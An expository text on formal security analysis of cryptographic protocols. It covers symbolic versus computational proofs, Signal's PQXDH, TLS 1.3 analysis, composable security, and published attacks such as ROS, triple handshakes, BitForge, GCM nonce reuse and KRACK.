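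Even a finite search can become too large. In one model in Verifpal, a teaching tool, the attacker could replace four values, with 2, 7, 7 and 527 candidates, which makes 51,646 combinations. Later stages of the search had hundreds of thousands. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* describes a 2026 version that tries replacements singly, then in pairs and triples, and skips sets that are too large. This version finishes a model of the Signal messaging protocol in minutes. But because it skips some combinations, a pass means only that it found no attack within its limits.

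### What each model can miss

| | Symbolic analysis | Computational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks it can miss | Those that use partial leaks, altered ciphertexts or algebra outside the rules | Those that use modes or stolen keys left out to keep the proof manageable |
| How much it can handle | Often a whole protocol, with several versions and modes | Usually the cryptographic core or selected modes |
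| Successful result | A theorem without probabilities | A bound on the attacker's advantage |
| When the proof fails | Often a step-by-step attack, which may be false | Usually no attack to examine |
| Typical effort | Weeks | Months |

The effort estimates come from Bhargavan's *Verifying Real-World Security Protocols*. They predate the AI agents that rebuilt an EasyCrypt proof in hours, so the gap may be narrowing.

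### Linking the two models

If every symbolic proof implied a computational one, designers could have both the automation and the stronger guarantee. Abadi and Rogaway (2000), in *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography*, proved a theorem of this kind for symmetric encryption. Such theorems are called computational soundness results.

Their messages consist of bits, keys, pairs and ciphertexts. To find out what an attacker can see in a message, one first works out which keys the attacker can recover from it, then replaces every ciphertext the attacker can't open with a blank box. For example, if a message contains the key K3 and the ciphertext {{K1}_K2}_K3, the attacker can remove the outer layer but not the inner one, so it sees a blank box encrypted under K3. Two messages are equivalent if they look the same after this replacement, apart from the names of the keys.

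The theorem states that if two messages are equivalent, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell their real, bit-string versions apart with more than a negligible advantage. It has several conditions:

- The attacker is passive. It receives a finished message and can't send anything to the participants.
- The messages contain no key cycles. A key must not encrypt itself, and two keys must not encrypt each other.
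- The encryption hides everything about a plaintext, including its length. It also hides whether two ciphertexts use the same key.

The proof rules out cycles because it must start with a hidden key that appears inside no other ciphertext. It replaces everything encrypted under that key with encryptions of 0. This removes any other keys that were inside those ciphertexts, so the proof can treat the next key in the same way. In a cycle, every key is inside a ciphertext, so there is no key to start with. Cycles can also make encryption insecure in practice. A designer could alter a secure scheme so that it outputs its key openly when asked to encrypt that key. An attacker in the usual game could not exploit this without already knowing the key, but a single ciphertext {K}_K would reveal K, even though the symbolic model would still treat that ciphertext as unreadable.

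Bana, Herzog and Scedrov (2009), in *Soundness and Completeness of Formal Encryption*, regard the ban on cycles and the need to hide lengths as the theorem's two weaknesses. Hiding lengths means padding every message to a maximum size, which most real systems avoid. Work after the theorem dropped its restriction to passive attackers. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built a library of idealized operations with a real implementation that is provably secure under active attack, and used it to prove Lowe's repaired protocol secure.

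These links are hard to establish for operations such as XOR because real bit strings satisfy equations that the symbols do not. Among any 129 strings of 128 bits each, some selection XORs to zero, and an attacker can find it quickly with linear algebra. With two-bit strings, three are enough. For example, 01, 10 and 11 XOR to 00. In a symbolic model, 129 independent random values never cancel, because a value cancels only with itself. A protocol that publishes 129 random 128-bit values and reveals its secret to anyone who names a selection that XORs to zero is therefore secure in the symbolic model but insecure in practice. Adding a rule for these cancellations to the model is difficult because they depend on the values' actual bits.

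Since soundness theorems come with such conditions, careful designers often analyze a protocol in both models separately.

### Signal's PQXDH handshake

In 2023 the messaging service Signal introduced PQXDH, a handshake that protects against attackers who record messages now and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. The previous handshake, X3DH, derived its key from up to four Diffie–Hellman results. PQXDH adds a secret from a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM). Alice uses Bob's KEM public key to create a fresh secret SS and a ciphertext from which Bob can recover it. Both then compute

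SK = KDF(DH1, DH2, DH3, DH4, SS),

where KDF is a function that turns its inputs into a key. Signal chose Kyber as the KEM, the scheme that became ML-KEM. Bob may be offline when Alice writes, so he uploads signed public keys to a server in advance.

*An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) modelled the protocol in ProVerif and CryptoVerif and treated the server as an attacker. It found no serious flaw in the design, but the specification allowed two attacks.

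#### Confusing two kinds of key

Bob signs both his elliptic-curve key and his KEM key with his identity key, and the specification did not require the two signed keys to have different encodings. If the encodings had the same length and format, a malicious server could send Alice the curve key in place of the KEM key, with its genuine signature. Alice would then run the KEM on a value that is not a KEM key. The KEM's security proof does not cover this case, so the attacker might be able to compute the shared secret SS. The opposite swap, sending the KEM key in place of the curve key, would weaken three of the four Diffie–Hellman values, so adding a secure KEM could have made the old protocol less secure.

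ProVerif returned a step-by-step attack when the model had ambiguous encodings and a rule that let the attacker recover a secret encapsulated to a curve key. In CryptoVerif, the same problem kept the researchers from completing the proof until they assumed that the encodings never overlap. Signal's app was safe from this attack because its two kinds of key have different lengths and start with a byte that identifies the algorithm.

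#### Re-encapsulation

The other attack concerns KEMs that simply encrypt a random secret with Bob's public key. Schmidt, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Signal Messenger's PQXDH*, present it roughly as follows:

1. The attacker steals the private key for one of Bob's KEM keys, PK1.
2. Acting as the server, the attacker gives Alice PK1. She creates SS and encrypts it, and the attacker decrypts the ciphertext.
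3. The attacker encrypts the same SS under another of Bob's keys, PK2, whose private key it does not have. It swaps the new ciphertext and the name of PK2 into Alice's message.
4. Bob decrypts SS with the private key for PK2 and completes the handshake.

Hashimoto (2025) describes the result as two users establishing the same key, which the attacker does not know. The Diffie–Hellman values protect that key for now, but an attacker who later breaks Diffie–Hellman can compute it, because they already have the KEM shared secret SS. One stolen KEM key therefore undermines the quantum protection of all Bob's other KEM keys, even after he deletes the stolen one.

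The standard definition of KEM security, which covers chosen-ciphertext attacks, doesn't rule out this attack. It protects the secret in a ciphertext made for an uncompromised key, but this attacker opens a ciphertext with a stolen key and then makes a new ciphertext. Kyber avoids the attack because it hashes the public key into the shared secret. Encrypting the same random message under PK2 gives Bob a different SS, so his session key doesn't match Alice's and he rejects her message. The KEMs HQC and BIKE tie the secret only to the ciphertext. *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2024) defines the extra binding property that the proof needs and proves that Kyber has it.

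#### What the two tools proved

Signal revised the specification to require distinct encodings. The revision also required Alice to authenticate the KEM public key along with her first message if the KEM doesn't already bind it to the secret. For the revised protocol, ProVerif proved secrecy and authentication for unlimited sessions and identified which combinations of stolen keys break them. CryptoVerif covered fewer combinations but showed that security follows from explicit assumptions about the curve, the signatures, the KEM, the hash function and the encryption. It also covered an attacker who records messages and later uses a quantum computer.

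The models omit some details of the protocol. Signal uses the same identity key for signatures and Diffie–Hellman, but the CryptoVerif model uses two separate keys because no precise security assumption covers this double use. The models also do not delete one-time keys, so the researchers did not prove protection against replayed messages. Omitting a detail can also produce false attacks. An early ProVerif model ignored a field that labels each key derivation, and ProVerif reported several attacks that the field prevents.

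Bhargavan and colleagues had their proofs within a month of the protocol's publication. In 2025, Signal announced SPQR, an extension that adds quantum protection to later messages. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that the formal analysis of SPQR started at the beginning of the design.

### TLS 1.3 and the IETF's triage team

Researchers analyzed TLS 1.3 while the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, was still writing it. Bhargavan lists handwritten cryptographic proofs for drafts 5, 9 and 10, a CryptoVerif proof for draft 18, and symbolic analyses of drafts 10, 18 and 20. The designers changed parts of the protocol to make such proofs easier. In 2016, Cas Cremers and colleagues used Tamarin to show that a proposed way for clients to authenticate themselves late in a resumed connection would let an attacker impersonate a client.

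The CryptoVerif proof does not cover downgrades to weaker options, so Bhargavan and colleagues used ProVerif to analyze them. Their model included TLS 1.2 because many servers support both it and TLS 1.3. In addition to the usual Dolev–Yao capabilities, the attacker could completely break any algorithm marked as weak. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so an attack in the model may not work in reality.

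They found the exact guarantee by asking ProVerif a series of questions. Is a client's message secret? No, if the attacker has stolen the server's private key. Is it secret if that key is safe? No, if the connection uses a weak encryption algorithm. They kept adding conditions until ProVerif found no more attacks. Besides an uncompromised server key, four remained:

- The connection uses strong authenticated encryption.
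- The connection uses a strong Diffie–Hellman group.
- The server never signs with a weak hash function.
- The server never uses the RSA key exchange of TLS 1.2.

The conditions on signatures and RSA apply to all the server's connections, so supporting old options for some clients can endanger others that use TLS 1.3. A proof of the TLS 1.3 handshake alone would not reveal this.

Connolly's *Proposal* (March 2024) suggested a panel to decide which later changes to TLS need a new analysis. The TLS working group now has a Formal Analysis Triage Team. According to IETF's *TLS FATT*, the group consults the team after adopting a draft. The team may say that nothing more is needed, or it may recommend updating an existing handwritten proof or building a formal model with a specific tool. If the team asks for an analysis, it judges the result before the group's last call for comments. Its answers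 are advice, and the working group still decides by consensus.

The team judges each case separately, without a fixed test. Sardar (2026), in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, asks for clearer criteria and complains that a draft's authors can contact the team directly while other members who do the analysis cannot. One extension passed with a small change and no formal analysis. But analysis of another, which would let a device prove what software it runs, found vulnerabilities, and the IETF set up a separate working group for the problem.

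As of May 2026, members also disagreed about a draft that uses ML-KEM without Diffie–Hellman. Sardar counted about 25 opponents and asked for a review by the triage team. In Sardar's ProVerif analysis, a key exchange that combines the two stays secure unless both are broken, while one that uses only ML-KEM fails if ML-KEM is broken. But the members disagree about how likely ML-KEM is to be broken, which a symbolic tool can't estimate.

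### Which analysis to use

Symbolic analysis is the better starting point for a new protocol, or for one with many modes, roles and kinds of key. The designer can quickly get an attack to study, and can rerun the analysis after every change. If one tool doesn't finish the analysis, another may. *Formal Verification of EDHOC-PSK*, an analysis of a key exchange still being standardized, uses a modelling language whose descriptions can be exported to both ProVerif and Tamarin.

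Computational analysis is necessary when security depends on details that a symbolic model omits, such as the number of messages under one key, partial leaks or XOR, and when a designer replaces one cryptographic component with another. For example, a symbolic model may represent two KEMs by the same perfect operation even though only one binds the secret to the public key.

A widely used key exchange should have both kinds of analysis, based on the same description of the protocol. When reading a symbolic result, an assessor should check whether the attacker's rules include the known weaknesses of the components. For a computational result, the assessor should check which modes and stolen keys the proof covers, since a symbolic analysis may be the only one that covers the rest.

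## Checking that security holds when protocols run together

ProVerif's results for Signal cover any number of simultaneous handshakes. Many proofs cover only a single run of a protocol, or runs that happen one after another. A real server handles thousands of runs at the same time, alongside other protocols that may share its keys. Schnorr blind signatures withstood attack when sessions ran one at a time, but running sessions of the same protocol concurrently was enough to break them.

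A blind signature lets a user obtain a signature on a message that the signer never sees. A bank could issue digital coins this way. It would sign each coin and charge the customer's account, but it could not recognize the coin when someone spent it. The security goal is that a customer who completes ℓ signing sessions cannot end up with ℓ + 1 signed coins.

### An extra signature from many open sessions

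The signer has a private number x and publishes the point X = xG, where G is a public point in a group of p elements. A pair (R, s) is a valid signature on a message if sG = R + cX, where c is the hash of R and the message. To issue a signature:

1. The signer picks a random number r and sends R = rG.
2. The user sends a challenge c.
3. The signer returns s = r + cx.

An honest user disguises R and c so that the signer cannot later link the signature to the session, but the attack works without this disguise. The attacker opens many sessions and collects all the signer's points before answering any. For each session, the attacker prepares two different messages, which gives two possible challenges to send.

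Suppose p is 7 and three sessions are open. The attacker can send 2 or 3 in the first session, 4 or 6 in the second, and 1 or 5 in the third. The lower options add up to 7, which is 0 modulo 7. Choosing the higher option adds 1 in the first session, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, so the attacker can make the three challenges add up to any number modulo 7.

1. The attacker adds the three points from the signer to get R*, and hashes R* with an extra message. Suppose the hash is 5, which is 4 + 1.
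2. The attacker picks the higher option where the gap is 4 or 1, and the lower option where it is 2. The challenges are 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 12, or 5 modulo 7.
3. The signer returns three responses. Their sum s* satisfies s*G = R* + 5X, so (R*, s*) is a valid signature on the extra message.

Each session also yields an ordinary signature, so the attacker has four signatures from three sessions. With real hashes, the gaps are not generally powers of two, but the attacker can multiply everything in a session by a constant that makes its gap the required power. The equations still hold because they are linear. The attacker needs enough powers of two to reach every number below p, so the attack takes about log₂ p sessions, or 256 for a 256-bit curve.

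Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues published this attack in *On the (in)security of ROS* (2021) and carried it out in a few seconds. ROS is the underlying problem about linear equations. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) have since reduced the number of sessions needed to about 0.725 · log₂ p, and forged a signature in seconds with 192 sessions. Attackers with fewer sessions can combine the method with an older one by David Wagner, so that a forgery with 128 open sessions takes about 2^32 operations. Wagner's method alone takes about 2^55 operations with 16 sessions.

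The attack fails if the signer finishes each session before opening the next. The hash in step 1 depends on every point from the signer, so the attacker must have all the points before sending the first challenge. But a service that signs for one customer at a time is hardly practical, since anyone could block it by leaving a session unfinished. Benhamouda and colleagues note that large web servers handle more than 10 million connections at once. Harding and Xu ask whether the scheme is still secure if the signer allows a small number of open sessions, such as two.

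Earlier proofs had guaranteed security only for a limited number of parallel sessions. The proof for a close relative, Okamoto–Schnorr blind signatures, requires Q^ℓ to be much smaller than p, where Q is the number of hashes the attacker computes, ℓ is the number of parallel sessions and p is the size of the group. For 2^60 hashes and a 256-bit group, this allows at most four sessions. A bank that put its own numbers into the theorem would have seen that the proof guaranteed nothing for a busy server. Some schemes for joint signatures by several people came with broader security claims, which the attack refuted. The attack also worked against the original version of FROST, a scheme in which several devices share a signing key, but FROST's designers had already changed it in July 2020.

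### Defining security beside any other protocol

A game with many open sessions would have exposed the problem with blind signatures, but it would not cover other protocols. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposed the UC framework, in which a proof about one protocol stays valid whatever runs beside it.

Commitments show why this is difficult. A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. Alice commits to a bid in an auction and opens the commitment later. Until then, nobody should learn the bid, and Alice should not be able to change it. One common method is to publish C = mG + tQ, where m is the bid, t is a random number, and G and Q are public points on an elliptic curve. Mallory, a rival bidder, can submit C + G, which is a commitment to m + 1, without knowing m. When Alice reveals m and t, Mallory reveals m + 1 and t, and wins. The auction fails even though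 Alice's bid stayed secret until she opened it and neither bidder changed a bid.

A UC proof starts from an ideal functionality, an imaginary trusted party that does the job perfectly. For commitment to a single bit b, it follows two rules:

1. When Alice sends "commit b", it stores b and tells Bob only that Alice has committed. It ignores any further attempt to commit.
2. When Alice sends "open", it sends b to Bob.

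Mallory's trick is impossible here because Mallory would have to give the trusted party a definite value at the start and would receive nothing of Alice's to calculate with.

The definition then compares two settings. In the real setting, Alice and Bob run the actual protocol, and an attacker controls the network and possibly one of the two parties. In the ideal setting, Alice and Bob give their inputs to the trusted party, and a program called the simulator replaces the attacker. Another program, the environment, represents the rest of the world. It chooses the inputs, receives the outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker or simulator throughout. At the end, it outputs a guess about which setting it is in.

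A protocol realizes the ideal functionality if, for every feasible attacker, there is a simulator such that no feasible environment can do noticeably better than a coin toss at guessing whether it is interacting with the real protocol and the attacker or with the trusted party and the simulator. The simulator can then achieve against the trusted party whatever the attacker can achieve against the real protocol, and the trusted party allows only what the functionality specifies.

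According to the composition theorem, a larger protocol that is secure with the trusted party remains secure when the real protocol replaces that party. The proof replaces one copy at a time, treating the larger protocol and all the other copies as part of the environment, which cannot detect the change. With n copies, the environment's total advantage is at most about n times its advantage against one copy.

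This argument works only because the environment can exchange messages with the attacker while the protocol runs. In a later tutorial, Canetti explains that a simpler definition, which compares the results of an isolated run, is too weak for protocols inside a larger system. The stronger definition also rules out a common proof technique. A simulator for an isolated protocol can rewind the attacker, returning it to an earlier state and trying a different message. A UC simulator cannot rewind the environment, because the environment represents everything outside the protocol, including other people on the internet.

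### Why commitment needs a trusted setup

Canetti and Fischlin, in *Universally Composable Commitments*, showed that two parties cannot realize ideal commitment by exchanging messages alone. The argument turns the simulator against the protocol:

1. Suppose Alice is dishonest and merely forwards messages. The environment secretly picks a bit b and runs the honest committing procedure through her.
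2. In the ideal setting, the simulator has to give the trusted party a bit when Alice commits. If it gives the wrong one, the environment notices when the commitment opens. The simulator must therefore work out b from the messages alone.
3. The simulator cannot rewind the environment. It has no advantage over an ordinary receiver, who sees the same messages.
4. A dishonest Bob can therefore run the simulator's program on a genuine commitment from Alice and learn her bit before she opens it. The protocol does not hide the bit after all.

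To avoid this, the simulator needs some power that Bob lacks. A common reference string, which a trusted source generates and everyone can read, can provide it. In the ideal setting, the simulator generates the string itself and can build in a secret trapdoor.

Alice can make a single-use commitment to a bit using a function g, which stretches a random 128-bit seed into 512 random-looking bits, and a random 512-bit reference string σ. She picks a seed u, sends g(u) to commit to 0 or g(u) XOR σ to commit to 1, and reveals u to open the commitment. To open the same commitment both ways, she would need two seeds whose outputs XOR to σ. There are 2^256 pairs of seeds and 2^512 possible strings, so the chance that such a pair exists is at most 2^-256.

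If Bob is dishonest, the simulator has to commit before it has Alice's bit. It picks seeds u0 and u1, sets σ = g(u0) XOR g(u1) and sends g(u0). It can later reveal u0 to open the commitment as 0, or u1 to open it as 1. If Alice is dishonest, the simulator has to extract her bit at once, so the reference string also includes a description of g that lets whoever generated it recognize g's outputs. The simulator generates this description, so it can tell whether Alice sent an output of g.

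Real users can neither read nor alter commitments as long as the source of the string is honest. A dishonest source could do either, so an assessor has to ask who generated the string, just as with the points in Dual EC.

### Shared keys and shared strings

The composition theorem assumes that different copies of a protocol share nothing. In practice, a server signs with the same long-term key in every session, and thousands of users may rely on one reference string. Researchers have developed several ways to handle such sharing.

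One is universal composition (UC) with joint state, which Canetti teaches together with signatures in *Selected Topics in Cryptography*. If a server puts a unique session identifier into every message it signs, a signature from one session is useless in another. The shared key then behaves like a separate key for each session, so the composition theorem applies again. An assessor can look for such identifiers even without a UC proof. Signal prevents the same sort of confusion by requiring different encodings for different kinds of signed keys.

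Joint state covers protocols designed to share a key safely, but anyone can use a public string or public key, including people who design a protocol to misuse it. Canetti, Dodis and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup*, point out that natural protocols can meet the strongest earlier definitions and still fail when run alongside a rogue protocol that uses the same setup. Their main example is deniability. Suppose Alice identifies herself to Bob with a protocol that should leave no evidence of their conversation. The transcript would prove nothing if Bob could have produced it without her. The UC proof shows only that a simulator could have done so, using a reference string it made itself with a trapdoor. Bob has to use the public string without a trapdoor and could not have faked the transcript, so it may convince a third party that Alice took part.

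Canetti and colleagues therefore let the environment use the same setup directly, which prevents the simulator from inventing its own. With an ordinary reference string, this makes ideal commitment impossible again, since the simulator has no more power than Bob. A richer setup solves this by letting each participant request a secret key tied to their own identity. Honest participants never need their keys, but the simulator can use the keys of dishonest participants.

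Constructive cryptography, developed by Ueli Maurer and Renato Renner, describes protocols as steps that turn weaker resources into stronger ones. A message authentication code turns an insecure channel and a shared key into an authenticated channel. Encryption turns the authenticated channel and a second key into a confidential channel. The description of each step lists the resources it uses up, so an analyst who wants to use one key for both steps must justify that separately.

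### Errors in the ideal functionality

A UC theorem is only as useful as its ideal functionality, which describes a trusted party and is surprisingly hard to write correctly. For signatures, the trusted party keeps a list of the messages that Alice has signed and accepts a signature only if the message is on the list. The description must also specify who chooses the signature strings, what happens once Alice is dishonest, and how to treat a request that names the wrong public key.

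*Universally Composable Signatures, Certification and Authentication* (Canetti, 2003) corrected flaws in the 2001 version of the signature functionality and in later versions. *How to Break and Repair a Universally Composable Signature Functionality* (Backes and Hofheinz, 2004) showed that no signature scheme could realize the version that Canetti and Tal Rabin had used. This refuted the claim that every scheme meeting the standard definition of signature security realizes that version. The claim is true of the repaired version.

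An ideal functionality can be too strong, as this one was, so that any proof that a scheme realizes it must contain an error. It can also be too weak, so that even a correct proof doesn't give larger protocols the guarantee they need. A 2023 functionality for adaptor signatures had both defects. These signatures reveal a secret when someone publishes them, which lets strangers swap coins between blockchains. Researchers showed in 2025 that no scheme could realize the functionality, and that even an ideal version would not have guaranteed the properties these swaps rely on. An assessor should read an ideal functionality as carefully as a security game, and check that it rules out every harmful event but no harmless ones.

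### Three TLS handshakes

TLS 1.2 and earlier versions had two features that researchers had mostly analyzed separately. Resumption lets a client and server skip the certificates and derive new keys from the master secret of an earlier session. Renegotiation lets them run a new handshake inside an open connection, for example when the client requests a page that requires a client certificate. After the renegotiation attack of 2009, the new handshake had to include a check value computed from the previous handshake on the same connection.

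*Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2014) showed that resumption defeated this repair. In the attack, Alice visits a site run by Mallory, who wants to impersonate her to Bob's server.

1. Mallory connects to Bob and passes the random values from each side to the other, but shows Alice Mallory's own certificate. Alice encrypts a fresh secret for Mallory, who decrypts it and encrypts it again for Bob. The master secret depends only on this secret and the random values, so it is the same on both connections.
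2. Alice later resumes her session with Mallory, who resumes the one with Bob. The short handshake names neither server, so Mallory can forward every message unchanged. The two new connections have the same keys and the same check value.
3. Mallory sends Bob a request that requires a client certificate. Bob's server starts a renegotiation, and Mallory forwards the messages between Bob and Alice. The check values match and Alice signs. Bob's server now attributes Mallory's request to her.

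Mallory does not learn the keys from the last handshake, but the request has already gone through. The attack works only if Alice uses the same certificate on both sites and her software accepts a different server certificate during renegotiation. Most of the programs that Bhargavan and colleagues tested did so without a warning. Refusing RSA key exchange did not always prevent the attack. In one Diffie–Hellman mode, Mallory could still get the same master secret on both connections by choosing a non-prime modulus, because no mainstream implementation fully checked that the modulus was prime.

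Other protocols relied on the master secret too. In PEAP, a login protocol for wireless networks, the user authenticates inside a TLS connection, and both sides mix the resulting key with one derived from the master secret. When a user moves to another access point, PEAP resumes the TLS session and skips the login. Mallory could let Alice log in once through a rogue access point, then resume the session and impersonate her on the network.

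The attack did not contradict the proofs for the TLS handshake. Most of them covered neither resumption nor renegotiation, one covered only resumption, and another covered only renegotiation. A further proof covered both but relied on the application to handle a change of identity correctly. Researchers later modelled the two features together in ProVerif, which found the attack automatically.

An ideal functionality for key exchange would not have ruled out step 1, because it normally lets a dishonest participant choose the key. A secret shared with Mallory protects nobody, so there is no reason to forbid this. But anyone using the functionality to prove resumption secure would have had to consider a Mallory who chooses the same key twice, and the proof would have failed there.

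Adam Langley, a TLS engineer at Google, wrote on ImperialViolet (2014) that the handshake "hashes in too little information, and always has". *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2015) fixes this by computing the master secret from a hash of the handshake messages, including the certificates, so sessions with different servers have different master secrets. TLS 1.3 also derives its keys from the handshake messages, and it no longer allows renegotiation.

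### BitForge and the missing check

A threshold wallet splits the private key of a cryptocurrency account among several devices, which sign together without ever assembling the key. In 2023 the wallet company Fireblocks announced flaws, collectively called BitForge, in products from more than 15 providers. The flaws concerned three published protocols, known as GG18, GG20 and Lindell17.

GG18 and GG20 rely on Paillier encryption, which lets a device calculate with numbers it cannot read. Given an encryption of k, a device that holds a key share x can produce an encryption of kx + β, where β is a random mask that hides the product. Paillier encryption works modulo a number N, which should be the product of two large primes. The device that will decrypt the result chooses N. Suppose Mallory controls that device and chooses an N divisible by 5. Let M be N/5, and let the honest device's share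 be 13.

1. Mallory sends an encryption of M in place of a random k.
2. The honest device returns an encryption of 13M + β. In the implementations that are easiest to attack, β is much smaller than M.
3. Modulo 5M, the number 13M equals 3M, so Mallory decrypts 3M + β. Dividing by M gives 3, which is the remainder of 13 divided by 5.

Real shares have 256 bits. If N has about sixteen different 16-bit prime factors, the remainders together determine the whole share. The protocols require Mallory to prove that k is small, but the small factors make it possible to cheat in that proof too.

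The GG18 and GG20 papers omitted the check. Fireblocks traced the flaw to the pseudocode in the specifications and concluded that every implementation should be considered vulnerable. In a competitor's account, *Security Analysis of BitForge Vulnerability in GG18/GG20 Protocol*, Max likewise writes that Safeheron's open-source version needed the repair because it followed the papers strictly.

The Lindell17 paper was correct, and Fireblocks attributes the flaw to wallets that handled failed signatures differently from the paper. The paper requires the devices to stop after a failure, because an attacker can send a message that makes signing succeed or fail depending on one bit of the other device's share. Wallets that continued leaked another bit with each attempt. *Key-Extraction Attacks in Leading Wallets* (2023) reports that extracting the key takes 256 signatures.

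Fireblocks' own protocols include the proof about N that GG18 and GG20 lack. The published version of those protocols has a UC security proof, while GG18 has a game-based one. A complete game-based proof would have needed the same check on N, because a dishonest device can choose its own N in GG18's game too, so the UC framework doesn't account for the difference.

### What composable proofs cost and who relies on them

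A UC proof usually takes more work than a game-based one. The author has to write an ideal functionality and a simulator that never rewinds, and may have to add a trusted setup or use a slower protocol to make the simulation possible. The definition can also reject protocols that have no known attack. For instance, the impossibility result for commitment shows that no simulator exists, but some commitment schemes may still be safe in some applications.

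Some types of scheme already provide the stronger guarantee. Signature schemes that meet the standard game-based definition also realize the repaired ideal functionality, and researchers have proved a similar equivalence for threshold signatures. The designer of a larger system can therefore apply the composition theorem to existing schemes.

Most of the standards discussed so far, including TLS 1.3 and ML-KEM, rely mainly on game-based proofs. So does the repaired version of FROST, which the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart, published in 2024. UC has had more influence on standards for password protocols. A game-based proof usually assumes that users choose their passwords independently from a fixed distribution. In the UC framework, the environment chooses the passwords, so the proof also covers people who reuse them, mistype them or pick variations of an old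 one.

The clearest example is OPAQUE, a protocol that lets a user log in without ever showing the server the password. Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Jiayu Xu gave a UC proof for it in 2018, and the Internet Research Task Force published a specification in July 2025. The task force's cryptography group also selected CPace, which has a UC proof too and lets two devices with the same password agree on a key. Both proofs treat hash functions as random oracles, but other protocols on the same device may use the same hash functions. Implementers therefore have to add the labels in the specification to each hash input, so that no other protocol hashes the same input for a different purpose.

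Researchers have also applied UC analysis to services already in use. Smart-ID, which provides logins and digital signatures to more than three million people in Belgium, Estonia, Iceland and other countries, splits signing between the user's phone and a server. *Universally Composable Server-Supported Signatures for Smartphones* (Snetkov, Vakarjuk and Laud, 2026) analyzes this kind of signature in the UC framework.

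## Preventing nonce reuse and misuse of cryptographic interfaces

Even a protocol that stays secure when run alongside any other depends on the calling program to use it correctly. A theorem about authenticated encryption typically holds only if the caller picks the key at random, never uses a nonce twice with the same key, and discards the decrypted message when the tag is wrong. These conditions are assumptions of the theorem, like the hardness assumption, but a cryptographic library often can't check whether the caller meets them. An assessor can list the conditions and identify which part of the deployed system ensures each one.

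### What one repeated nonce reveals in AES-GCM

AES-GCM encrypts in counter mode. The sender appends a 32-bit counter to a 96-bit nonce to form blocks J0, J1, J2 and so on, then encrypts J1 and the later blocks under the key k and uses the results as pads for the message. Two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce therefore get the same pads, which reveals the XOR of the messages, as with a reused one-time pad.

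A repeated nonce does even more damage to the tags. GCM computes them with an authentication key H, which is the encryption of the all-zero block and so stays the same for every message under k. The calculation treats 128-bit blocks as elements of a finite field, in which adding two blocks means XORing them and division by any nonzero block is possible. For a ciphertext of one block C, with no additional data, the tag is

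T = C·H² + L·H + E_k(J0),

where L is a block that encodes the lengths. The last term is a mask that depends on the nonce. As long as each mask is new, the tags reveal nothing useful about H.

Suppose the sender encrypts two different one-block messages with the same nonce. The masks are equal, and so are the lengths. Subtracting one tag from the other, which in this field is the same as adding them, leaves

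T1 + T2 = (C1 + C2)·H².

The attacker has seen both ciphertexts and both tags, so one division gives H². Every element of this field has exactly one square root, and squaring H² 127 times gives H. If the messages are longer or differ in length, the attacker instead gets a polynomial that has H among its roots. Solving it gives a short list of candidates for H, and another repeated nonce usually narrows the list to one.

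An attacker who knows H can tamper with any message encrypted under the same AES key, including messages whose nonces never repeated, without learning that key. To change a one-block ciphertext from C to C′, the attacker adds (C + C′)·H² to its tag.

Antoine Joux described this attack while NIST was standardizing GCM. *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries* (Böck, Zauner et al., 2016) explains that he called it the "forbidden attack" because the rules of cryptanalysis normally forbid repeating a nonce. GCM's security theorem also assumes unique nonces, so the attack doesn't contradict it.

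### Reinstalling a Wi-Fi key

WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, shows how an attacker can make an honest device repeat its nonces. A client and a router first run a four-message handshake to derive a session key from a shared secret, such as the network password. They then encrypt traffic with that key and a nonce that goes up by one with each message. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker sits between the two devices:

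1. The router sends the third handshake message. The client installs the session key, sets its nonce to 0 and sends a confirmation.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation. The client begins to send encrypted data.
3. The router concludes that its message got lost and sends it again. The attacker lets it through.
4. The client installs the same key again and resets the nonce to 0. Its next messages repeat nonces that it has already used.

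The attacker can then decrypt and replay messages. If the network uses GCM, the attacker can also forge messages in both directions.

Researchers had proved both the handshake and WPA2's usual encryption mode secure more than a decade earlier. The handshake proof still holds because the attacker never learns the session key. The theorem about the encryption mode also holds, but it assumes that nonces never repeat under the same key, and the client violates that assumption. Neither proof addressed how often a client may install a key.

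Repairing WPA2 took several attempts. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both, partly by using a power-saving feature that nobody had thought relevant to security. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) models the handshakes, the power-saving mode and the encryption together in Tamarin. It drops the usual assumption of perfect encryption and gives the attacker a rule for exploiting repeated nonces. The model exhibits the 2017 attack and its variants when no countermeasures are included. With a suitable set of countermeasures, Tamarin proves that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. An assessor who reads a symbolic proof should look for such a rule, since a model with perfect encryption cannot represent the effects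 of a repeated nonce.

### Repeated nonces in TLS

Programmers can also cause nonces to repeat without an attacker's involvement. In TLS 1.2, 32 bits of each GCM nonce come from the handshake, and the sender chooses the other 64 and sends them unencrypted. The standard required these 64-bit values to be unique but gave programmers little guidance on how to choose them.

In January 2016, Böck and colleagues collected nonces from the 48 million internet addresses that accepted browser connections. They found 184 servers that repeated a nonce, including some belonging to Visa, the German stock exchange and a Polish banking association. Of these servers, 23 always used zero, 84 used a random value once and zero from then on, and 66 used one particular value twice before switching to a counter. Some of the faulty devices were load balancers made by Radware, which fixed them. Böck and colleagues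 suspected that software on some devices ignored an error from the random number generator and used whatever was in memory, but could not confirm this.

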